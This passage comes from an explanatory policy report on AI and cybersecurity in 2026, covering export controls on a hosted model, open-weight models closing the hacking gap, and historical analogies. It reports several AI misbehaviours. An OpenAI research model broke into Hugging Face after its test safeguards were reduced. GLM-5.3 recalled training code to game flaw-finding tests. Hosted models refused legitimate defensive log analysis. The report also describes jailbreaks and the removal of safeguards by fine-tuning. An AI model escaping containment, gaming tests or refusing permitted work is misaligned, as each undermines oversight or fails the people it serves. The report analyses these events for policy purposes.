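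The comparison with PGP fails on the most important point, because one company could turn off Fable 5, whereas the government could not recall PGP once thousands of people had their own copies. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a narrower lesson from the 1990s, that export controls work poorly against software that people can copy for almost nothing, and they apply it to open-weight models. The lesson would also apply to Fable 5 if somebody stole and published its parameters.

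The comparison is closer on the law and on the availability of alternatives. In both cases, officials stretched the meaning of "export" to cover something new, and foreigners could get at least part of the same ability elsewhere. According to Anthropic's tests, they could get every ability described in Amazon's report.

Commercial encryption software is a closer parallel to this case than PGP. In the 1990s, American customers often got the weaker export version too. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so both groups lost access to Fable 5 and later got the stricter classifier.

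Woodward and Rogoyski also compare Fable 5 with satellite navigation. The United States controlled GPS, deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis. Its allies did not want to depend on GPS, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Such a control can work within hours, but it may become less useful over the years as foreign customers look for models that Washington can't switch off.

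### What rules followed

The arrangements that followed are mostly voluntary. To settle the dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group whose members it had disclosed to the government, and called this a short-term step. It released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September, and in October Anthropic opened three levels of access for security professionals. Neither the executive order nor the settlement created a public test that a model must pass before release.

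Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so that companies and officials can agree on which ones are urgent. It proposed four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | Even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | Works for a narrow task | Works for many kinds of attack |
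| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge to find | Already widely known online |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first two of the four scores. The first score depends on what else is available, so the same jailbreak becomes less serious as other models improve. Companies would need to agree on how to combine the scores and on who has the final say when a company rates its own product. The scale could help officials tell a minor jailbreak from a dangerous one, but it would not require them to leave a model online.

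Members of Congress wanted firmer rules. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The members asked whether other public models had the same abilities and whether the department had consulted other agencies, which they believed the law required. At the July hearing, Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary.

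Kessler expected more rules on releasing frontier models and named the June executive order as the current framework, but told the hearing that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". So in practice, a developer may skip the voluntary scheme but risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead publish the technical limits above which a model needs a licence, so every developer would know them in advance.

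## Open-weight models and how long a head start lasts

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Restricting a hosted model therefore only delays access to similar abilities until a developer publishes the weights of a model that is about as good. For hacking ability, that took four to seven months in mid-2026, according to British government tests.

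### What users get from the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights (its parameters) can run it on their own machines. A hospital, for example, can use it on patient records without sending them to an AI company. Users pay only for the computing and can train the model further for a particular job. They can also count on the model not changing, which Fable 5's customers could not do in June.

Open weights also help researchers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some research on how models work internally needs direct access to the parameters. Outsiders with the weights can also check a developer's claims about safety, or adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with the Chinese developer Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its own models.

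Open weights also reduce dependence on a few suppliers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count that found public cloud computing centres in only 39 countries, and only 30 of those had centres offering the specialised chips that AI needs. Most other countries cannot train a leading model, but people there can download a smaller one and run it on ordinary servers. The biggest open models are less useful to them because they take many chips to run. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for its model Kimi K3.

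In July 2026 an open model helped Hugging Face, whose website distributes most open models, investigate a recent break-in by one of OpenAI's research models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes the incident. The company's staff wanted AI to help sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands, which the models' safeguards treated as an attack. The staff finished the job with Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, and nobody has measured how often defenders run into this problem.

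### What the developer gives up

The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, ban users, put classifiers in front of the model and improve them after each attack. These measures depend on controlling access, so they stop working once the weights are public. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove those refusals with further training. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that it can take only minutes and a few dozen training examples to undo even the methods meant to resist such tampering.

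A study by the institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data was more than ten times as effective against harmful retraining as adding defences afterwards. This probably works better for biology than for hacking, though, because a model that is good at writing and debugging code has already learned much of what it needs to find security flaws.

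Hosted models can have the same weakness if customers are allowed to train them. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's training service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can close or monitor that service. Z.ai can't control copies of its models on other people's computers, and if it improves a safeguard, the new version helps only where users install it. Owners of unpatched Windows machines had the same choice during the worm outbreaks, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old version.

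Removable safeguards still have some value, since many people who would misuse a model won't bother to remove them or don't know how. The largest models are also expensive to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to come mainly from well-funded groups.

### The July 2026 test

In July the UK AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well.

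The main test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. A technical person with little security experience could do eighteen of them, and eight needed an expert with more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The institute also tested the models on attacks against simulated networks, including the 32-step attack it had used to test Mythos in April.

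| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed model on the short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| How much earlier that model came out | 4 months | 5 months |
| Result on the 32-step attack | As far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost 7 months earlier | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out 7 months earlier |
| Cost per short task | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |
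| Cost of one full attempt at the 32-step attack | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 |

The institute puts the lag at four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. It has probably narrowed, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from only two models. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, so it was further behind overall than at hacking.

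Cost may matter as much as the lag. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model, though each would probably get less far. The institute used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other companies, so actual costs may differ. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time.

UK AISI lists other limits. It did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It is less confident in the results from simulated networks because it has only a few of them. Those networks also had no defenders. Finally, UK AISI could not predict from the test whether open models would soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

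### Has an open model caught up with Mythos?

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available online on 16 July and published its weights eleven days later. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested the model and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading closed models. The models can be roughly compared by the average number of steps they completed in the 32-step attack.

| Model | Released | Open weights | Average steps |
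|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026, to chosen organisations | No | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Yes | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes | 17 |
| Leading US models in the Kimi K3 comparison | 2026 | No | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The gap was wider in a test of writing exploits for 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The best closed models reached the hardest stage, making the target run any code the attacker likes, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it for none. Kimi K3 had therefore not caught up in exploit writing, which was Anthropic's main reason for holding Mythos back.

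Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). During that time, selected security partners tested it. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets people do almost anything with them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

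According to the description page *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and improved only through further training, which more than doubled its scores on exploit tests. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", although Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model on security tasks. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough skill and computing power could in principle have done something similar without telling anyone.

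Anthropic thinks the head start is over. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived less than six months after Mythos was announced. In June, Anthropic had expected this to take 6 to 12 months. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and benefits if open weights look dangerous, but it has little to gain from admitting that a free model has caught up.

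Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos, but not quite as well. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry combined many tests for Epoch AI and found GLM-5.3 about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, when Mythos was not yet public. With the same lag, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview in October or November.

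The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out thirteen multi-stage attacks on simulated networks. The model refused none of the thirteen and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on this set, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

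Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. It had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had recalled the original code from its training, which can reveal what was changed (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Closed models do this too. Recalling the code helps less when a flaw has been in the program from the beginning, because there is no clean version to compare it with.

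### The first two months after GLM-5.3

If Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic feared, the release of GLM-5.3's weights should have led to visible harm. In early October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that little had changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April, with more attacks but no sudden increase in danger.

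Later that month, developers and researchers announced so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) nervously answered "mostly not". Lambert still expected the industry to cope, but conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

Neither the quiet September nor the busy October proves much. Many of October's announcements came from people repairing software, and nobody has shown what part open models played in them. A careful attacker might also use a new flaw for months before anyone noticed, as the attackers in Bilge and Dumitraș's study of Windows computers did. In an example Lambert cites, Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal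 would still have to get people to visit the page before Mozilla fixed the flaw.

### Measuring risk against the alternatives

Many arguments about open weights are about what to compare them with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor and colleagues, argues that the relevant risk is what open models add to what people could already do with other models or ordinary tools. An open model that writes scam emails adds little risk if scammers can already get such emails elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues found that, in most areas, too little research had made this comparison to judge the risk.

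Comparing a new model with those already available is sensible, and Anthropic made the same kind of comparison when it tested Amazon's jailbreak against weaker models. But a reviewer who compared each new model only with the last might never object to a series of small steps, even if together they took models from harmless to dangerous within a year. On the Chrome test, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 scored 32% a month later. Also comparing each model with those from a fixed earlier date would reveal the cumulative change.

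The answer also depends on who the attacker is. An intelligence agency may have a comparable model of its own or steal one, so a public release gives it little, while a teenager with a grudge may have no other way to get such a model.

### Using the time to adapt

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that nobody can keep a new AI ability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. She calls the time between its first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and thinks governments should use that time to prepare for everyone having it. The AI Security Institute draws much the same lesson from its figures, that defenders have a short time to get ready. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their own defence.

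Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put less weight on the delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that society should mainly become more resilient, meaning better able to prevent harm and recover from it, whatever models people have. A model that writes a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for a sales campaign or a scam, but email filters and banks' fraud checks have more information to use. They also warned that restricting powerful models to a few companies creates single points of failure.

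Better defences are useful whether or not anyone withholds a model, but they take a long time to put in place. Microsoft and British lawmakers both needed years to introduce safer defaults after the worms. Even with Project Glasswing's money and clear task, maintainers had announced patches for only 12% of the reported flaws by November. A lag of four to seven months gives a well-staffed company enough time to repair its most important programs, but most of the slower changes that resilience requires take longer, so they have to begin before anyone knows which model will make them urgent.

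### Withholding weights above a threshold

Others would keep some weights private altogether. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) proposed that developers open a model only after showing they can control its risks. They would release less dangerous models openly and give vetted users limited access to the rest. UK AISI also lists withholding the weights of high-risk models as a strong defence.

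Their main reason is that a developer can always publish weights later but can never take them back. The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence about the next, more capable model. Tse and colleagues agree that open models need a wider margin of safety than hosted ones and that developers should act on earlier warning signs. Z.ai endorsed this position three months after it announced GLM-5.3. Their framework also includes how well society can withstand an attack, so an ability too dangerous to release this year might be acceptable once defences improve.

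A threshold works only if other developers keep to it. Özcan and colleagues admit that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous. American officials could order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but they have no such power over a model from Beijing that is already on computers around the world.

Withholding also leaves some defenders without tools. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access of Mythos and said that open-source developers and small security teams should have such tools too. Gomes goes further and argues that restriction without a supervised alternative can make everyone less safe, because people move to channels that nobody watches. The evidence for this is mostly about smuggled chips and employees who use chatbots their company has banned. It shows that people get around controls, but not that attackers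 do more damage as a result.

### Commey's model of the race

Commey built a mathematical model of one part of this dispute, whom a restriction delays. In its basic example, a skilled attacker who is denied access to an AI model takes about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute. A defender without special access takes about 1.43 years, perhaps because defenders obey the law and have less money. After one year, the attacker has a 61% chance of having found a substitute and the defender 50%. Continuing the restriction would then hold back a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers. It would also still hold back nearly all unskilled attackers, and whether it is worthwhile depends largely on how much harm they would do.

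The model also covers programmes like Glasswing, in which chosen defenders get a model early and the public gets it later:

1. The developer gives the model to chosen defenders and sets a date for public release, *t* years away.
2. The defenders finish putting protection in place at a rate of *m* a year, which means after 1/*m* years on average. If *m* is 2, they take six months on average.
3. Attackers find a substitute at a rate of *s* a year, by stealing the model, copying it from its answers or downloading a rival one.
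4. The head start has worked if the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

The chance of this is

*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

The first part is the chance that the defenders win a race with no time limit. If they work twice as fast as the attackers, they win two times in three. The second part is the chance that either side finishes before the release date. If neither does, the public release ends the race with the defenders still unprotected. The table uses Commey's illustrative rate for attackers, *s* = 0.95.

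| Average time defenders need | Public release after 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (*m* = 4) | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| 6 months (*m* = 2) | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 1 year (*m* = 1) | 20% | 32% | 44% | 51% |

If the defenders need a year and the release is six months away, they have a 32% chance of finishing in time. Postponing the release by another six months raises this to 44%. Halving the time they need raises it to 52% without delaying the release. With these numbers, funding maintainers may therefore help more than a longer delay.

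The rate assumed for attackers may be too slow. With *s* = 2, they need six months on average, which is closer to the lag that UK AISI measured. The chances with a release after six months then fall from 52% to 43%, and from 32% to 26%. But Commey warns against equating the measured lag with the time attackers need. Attackers may steal a model before an open one appears, or take months to put an open one to use.

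The formula is simple because it assumes that attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in the fiftieth, and that their progress is independent of the defenders'. In reality, everyone with enough computing power could get GLM-5.3 on the same day. The formula also treats protection as a single event, while real patches reach some users in a day and others never. Commey leaves out patches that fail, chosen defenders who leak the AI model, and attackers who learn about a flaw from its patch.

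A fuller version of the model adds the benefits of access, harm from unskilled attackers and the drawback of not being able to recall an AI model after release. It compares four policies: permanent restriction, a head start for defenders, release of the weights with safeguards, and release with almost no safeguards. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and release with almost no safeguards in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change a good deal with the range of assumptions. When Commey allowed more extreme values, permanent restriction rose to 32%, almost level with release with safeguards.

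All of the rates are illustrative. Commey lists six quantities that would have to be measured before the model could guide a real decision, including how long attackers take to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. The defenders' time can't yet be measured even for Glasswing, because Anthropic's figures don't cover users installing the patches.

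## What the cases have in common and where AI differs

The three gaps from before modern AI lasted between ten and twenty years. Most of the AI gaps are still open, so their lengths are counted only up to early December 2026.

| Case | Wide access | First large harm or proven attack | Adequate practice normal | Length of gap | What closed or narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption on the web | April 1995 | 1998, a machine breaks DES | About 2015 | About 20 years | Encryption by default, then free certificates |
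| Worms on Windows computers | April 1995 | July 2001, Code Red | About 2005 | About 10 years | Safer defaults, once Microsoft had an interest in them |
| Published attack tools | April 1995, SATAN | January 2003, Slammer | About 2014 | About 19 years | Disclosure deadlines and bug bounties |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | March 2023, data leak | Not yet | 4 years so far | Company fixes, some under pressure from regulators |
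| Assistants that read email and files | November 2023 | Earlier in 2023, attacks on Bing Chat | Not yet | 3 years so far | Central repairs and limits on access |
| OpenClaw | January 2026 | January 2026, malicious add-ons | Not yet | 10 months so far | Patches and scans of add-ons |
| Claude Mythos | June 2026, through Fable 5 | April 2026, exploits in tests | Not yet | Almost 6 months so far | Early access for defenders |
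| Jailbreak of Fable 5 | June 2026 | June 2026, Amazon's finding | July 2026, for that jailbreak | 3 weeks | A new classifier, after a government order |
| Open-weight models good at hacking | August 2026, GLM-5.3 | October 2026, Firefox exploits in tests | Not yet | 3 months so far | Nothing yet |

### How other dates would change the lengths

Each gap starts when the public gets access and ends when protection becomes the default. For both encryption and worms, it starts when the internet opened to commercial traffic. The encryption gap starts then rather than in 1998, when the standard cipher failed, because eavesdroppers could already read unencrypted messages without breaking a cipher.

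The worm gap ends about a year after Microsoft released the update that switched on the Windows firewall, because customers first had to install it. The gap for attack tools ends with Google's adoption of a 90-day deadline, though this end date is the least certain of the three. The chatbot gap starts with ChatGPT because little harm from GPT-2 is known. Mythos Preview never reached the public, so its gap starts with Fable 5, a model of the same class. GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos at hacking.

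Other choices are reasonable, and some change the result a great deal.

| Case | Another reasonable choice | Length with that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Start in 1976, with Diffie and Hellman's paper | 39 years |
| Worms | Start in 1988, with the Morris worm | 17 years |
| Attack tools | End in October 2000, with CERT's 45-day deadline | 5½ years |
| ChatGPT | Count only users' control over training on their conversations | 5 months |
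| Assistants | Start in September 2022, with the first prompt injections | Over 4 years so far |
| OpenClaw | Start with its first release in late 2025 | About a year so far |
| Claude Mythos | Start in August 2026, when GLM-5.3 became free to download | 3 months so far |
| Jailbreak of Fable 5 | Count jailbreaks of all chatbots since ChatGPT | 4 years so far |
| Open-weight models | Start in 2019, with the full GPT-2 | 7 years so far |

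The lengths of these gaps are too uncertain to show whether security catches up faster now than it used to. The comparison is also biased toward short recent gaps, because a long gap that began recently can't have ended yet. The only AI gap that has closed lasted three weeks, but a chatbot gap as long as encryption's could not end before 2042.

The time before the first attack differs more clearly. It was three to eight years in the older cases and at most four months in the AI cases. For email assistants and Mythos, researchers demonstrated attacks before the public could use the product. The time is shorter partly because far more people now look for flaws. Most of the AI dates also mark a researcher's demonstration, while Code Red and Slammer did real damage.

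### Known practice left unapplied

In some cases people already knew what to do. Most of the worms exploited flaws that the software's maker had already patched, and websites could legally have used strong encryption for many years before most did. People also already knew how to address problems like OpenClaw's weak passwords and unchecked add-ons.

Woodward and Rogoyski blame the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, on the people who ran the test, because they reduced the models' safeguards and did not isolate them properly. They argue that any organisation can practise containment without owning a leading model. They also note that attackers who use AI have so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and conclude that AI does not yet give attackers a way into well-maintained systems. The Hugging Face break-in fits poorly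 with that conclusion, since by Woodward and Rogoyski's own account the models used a previously unknown flaw.

These gaps shrank mostly through changes that required no action from users, such as a firewall that was already on or a certificate that renewed itself. Such changes usually came when somebody with control over many machines had a reason to act. Law was slower. Britain's ban on shared factory passwords took effect more than seven years after Mirai.

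The backlog of flaws that Mythos found is a harder version of the same problem, because maintainers know how to patch but have too little time. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company's repairs as a queue of flaws waiting to be fixed. Finding flaws faster helps only while staff can keep up. Beyond that point the queue grows, and overloaded staff get worse at picking out the urgent flaws. The paper recommends more repair capacity and fewer connections between systems, so that one break-in does less damage.

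Anthropic's public figures show how much faster flaws can be reported than patched. Between 22 May and 2 November 2026, the company reported about 21 flaws a day to open-source maintainers, while the number of known patches grew by about three a day. At that rate, the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take almost four years to patch, even if Anthropic reported no more. The true backlog is smaller, since the count includes duplicates and quietly fixed flaws.

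### Gaps with no known remedy

Nobody has a general fix for prompt injection or jailbreaks, or a way to stop people from retraining an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. The new classifier for Fable 5 dealt with one jailbreak. Companies have reduced these risks by limiting what an assistant can access, fixing hosted products centrally and watching for misuse.

Until 1976, encryption was in a similar position because strangers had no practical way to agree on a key over a network. Diffie and Hellman solved that problem, but most web users did not benefit for almost four decades. SQL injection also remained common for years after programmers had a complete fix. Finding a remedy thus turns a gap caused by the lack of a solution into one caused by the delay in applying it.

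That wait could be short for hosted assistants, which a few companies can update centrally, but longer for software that people run themselves.

### Does history repeat itself closely enough to help?

*GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models analyse policy, is a rare attempt to measure this. It sorts 57 chains of events by how governance failed. Historical examples from outside AI raised the accuracy of this sorting on unseen cases from 75% to 83%, which suggests that some AI failures follow older patterns. But the eight-point gain is only modest support for this, because the categories themselves are uncertain: a labeller working without examples agreed with them only 56% of the time.

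Whether a particular lesson carries over depends mostly on the features of the technology. One such feature is the cost of building it. Philip Zimmermann could write PGP largely alone, while Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a leading AI model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such models, so a government that wants to control the newest ones has only a few companies to deal with.

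Older AI abilities quickly become cheap to reproduce. According to the same estimates, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a $50 million training run would cost about $2.2 million three years later, even if chips got no cheaper. The lesson from encryption, that determined outsiders will build their own, therefore applies better to older AI systems than to the newest ones.

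How easily a technology can be copied matters as much as its cost. Gomes argues that open weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and that governments should therefore control the chips. In January 2025 the US government put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The next administration cancelled the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

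Whether a technology can be withdrawn also depends on who holds the copies, as PGP and hosted models show. Western governments restricted machines and blueprints during the Cold War, whereas the June 2026 order restricted access to a running service. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this the main legal novelty.

### Repairing AI, and repairing everything else

Hosted AI products are easier to secure than most earlier software because the provider can update them centrally. But AI also helps people attack ordinary software, and users still have to install the patches for much of it themselves.

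Users used to have some time to install patches before worms exploited the flaws. Code Red, Blaster and Conficker each appeared a few weeks after the relevant patch, and WannaCry, in 2017, appeared after 59 days. Turning a patch into an exploit required expertise that few people had.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), measured how much of that time is left. The researchers gave Mythos 18 security fixes for Firefox. It produced its first working exploit in under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Half of the fixes had taken at least 19 days to get from Firefox's public code into a release users could install. On Windows, where the source code is secret, Mythos built eight complete exploits from 21 fixes at an average cost of about $2,000 each. A relatively fast Windows update service needs about a week to offer a patch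 to 90% of a company's machines.

These exploits were not complete attacks. The Firefox test used only the part of the browser that runs websites' code, and a real attacker must also find victims and avoid detection. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later study in which GLM-5.3 turned unreleased Firefox fixes into one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a company can't stop attackers from using it by cutting off their accounts.

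Coordinated disclosure is under strain for the same reason. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw well before the public patch, with little more than a rumour to go on.

A small calculation shows what this does to deadlines. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a software maker deciding when to patch, that a patch costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days it takes, and that a secret flaw costs users *d* dollars a day. The total cost is lowest when the patch comes out on day

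√(3,600,000 / *d*)

If *d* is $1,000, the best day is day 60. If AI helps attackers rediscover the flaw and *d* rises to $4,000, the best day is day 30. Makers still need a deadline, but 90 days was a compromise for when attackers were slower. A shorter deadline helps only if somebody can write the patch in time, and many volunteer maintainers already can't.

### Attack and defence

AI can also shorten defenders' work. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers had known about, in time for developers to patch it. IBM's breach survey reports that companies with extensive security AI lose over $2 million less per breach, though such companies may be better run in other ways. "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", wrote Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, after its developers fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos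 found (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Mozilla had early access to the model and more than 100 developers to work on the repairs, while a small hospital with old equipment has neither. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientist Rebecca Slayton, who argued that the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs each organisation to build and manage its skills. AI could therefore help Mozilla and harm the hospital at the same time, and an average of the two effects would not be accurate for either organisation.

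Unreliable AI tools also favor attackers, who can use a tool that fails nine times in ten. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defenders in critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt because there are no standard ways to check the tools' quality. The report also cautions that a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection, so we can't tell from attack counts alone which side is gaining.

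### RAND's comparison with four technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or scientists had managed them.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
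|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe policy around 1975. The "No" for the internet's risks describes its beginnings, when few people foresaw a danger to safety or national security. The Morris worm appeared in 1988, 14 years after the internet's basic design was published. Rules based on the internet's risks in 1974 would have been badly suited to 1988, and the same could happen with AI. Vermeer calls this the Collingridge dilemma, meaning that a technology is easiest to change before anyone can see its effects.

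Vermeer argues that the suitable governance model depends on how AI develops. Dangerous AI that needs huge resources and traceable hardware might suit international oversight like that for nuclear technology. Private groups could set standards for harmless AI, as they do for the internet. For AI that is dangerous and easy to build, Vermeer warns against aggressive controls like those the US government tried to impose on encryption.

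That warning rests on the history of encryption policy as well as the ease of copying software. In 1979 the National Security Agency began discussing its concerns openly with academics, and for a time they agreed on a limited review of research. The agreement broke down as businesses came to need encryption and felt shut out of decisions. Officials then defended national security against the economic interests of U.S. companies and lost much of the industry's trust. The weak ciphers allowed for export also outlasted the policy. Vermeer links export-grade encryption to flaws that researchers revealed in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard used by emergency services.

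The order against Fable 5 repeated part of this by cutting off American customers and alarming allies. But Fable 5 is a hosted model that is expensive to build, so Vermeer's warning applies less to that order than it would to an attempt to restrict GLM-5.3.

Vermeer prefers genetic engineering as the comparison for dangerous AI that is easy to build. In the early 1970s, biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming them. The community was fairly small and the question was narrow and technical. The later question of whether to edit human embryos involved many more people, who disagreed about ethics as well as safety. A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 despite existing rules. AI companies in 2026 compete for large profits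 across several countries, so their situation looks more like that of embryo editing. Z.ai did hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, but it alone decided how long to wait.

### What the nuclear comparison is good for

The most systematic study of a historical analogy for AI, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), covers only nuclear technology. It began with a search of academic databases and the web, which found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

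Critics of the nuclear analogy usually object that AI is software, that private companies lead its development and that nobody agrees on the risks. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It can also show what won't work. Many works on an international agency for AI, for instance, conclude that inspectors could not track software as they track uranium. Even controls on chips differ from nuclear controls, since chips are not radioactive and leaked weights have no direct nuclear equivalent.

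The philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and found that Soviet spies got its secrets despite extreme security. Ord concluded that an AI developer should not put off safety work until just before it builds a powerful system, because its head start over rivals would be short. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, although that doesn't show that anyone stole Anthropic's secrets.

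Hatz's favourable verdict needs some caution because the review left out works that did not engage closely with nuclear history or make recommendations for AI. It therefore contains mostly works by people who found the comparison worth pursuing, and would have excluded a brief dismissal of it.

### How people choose their comparisons

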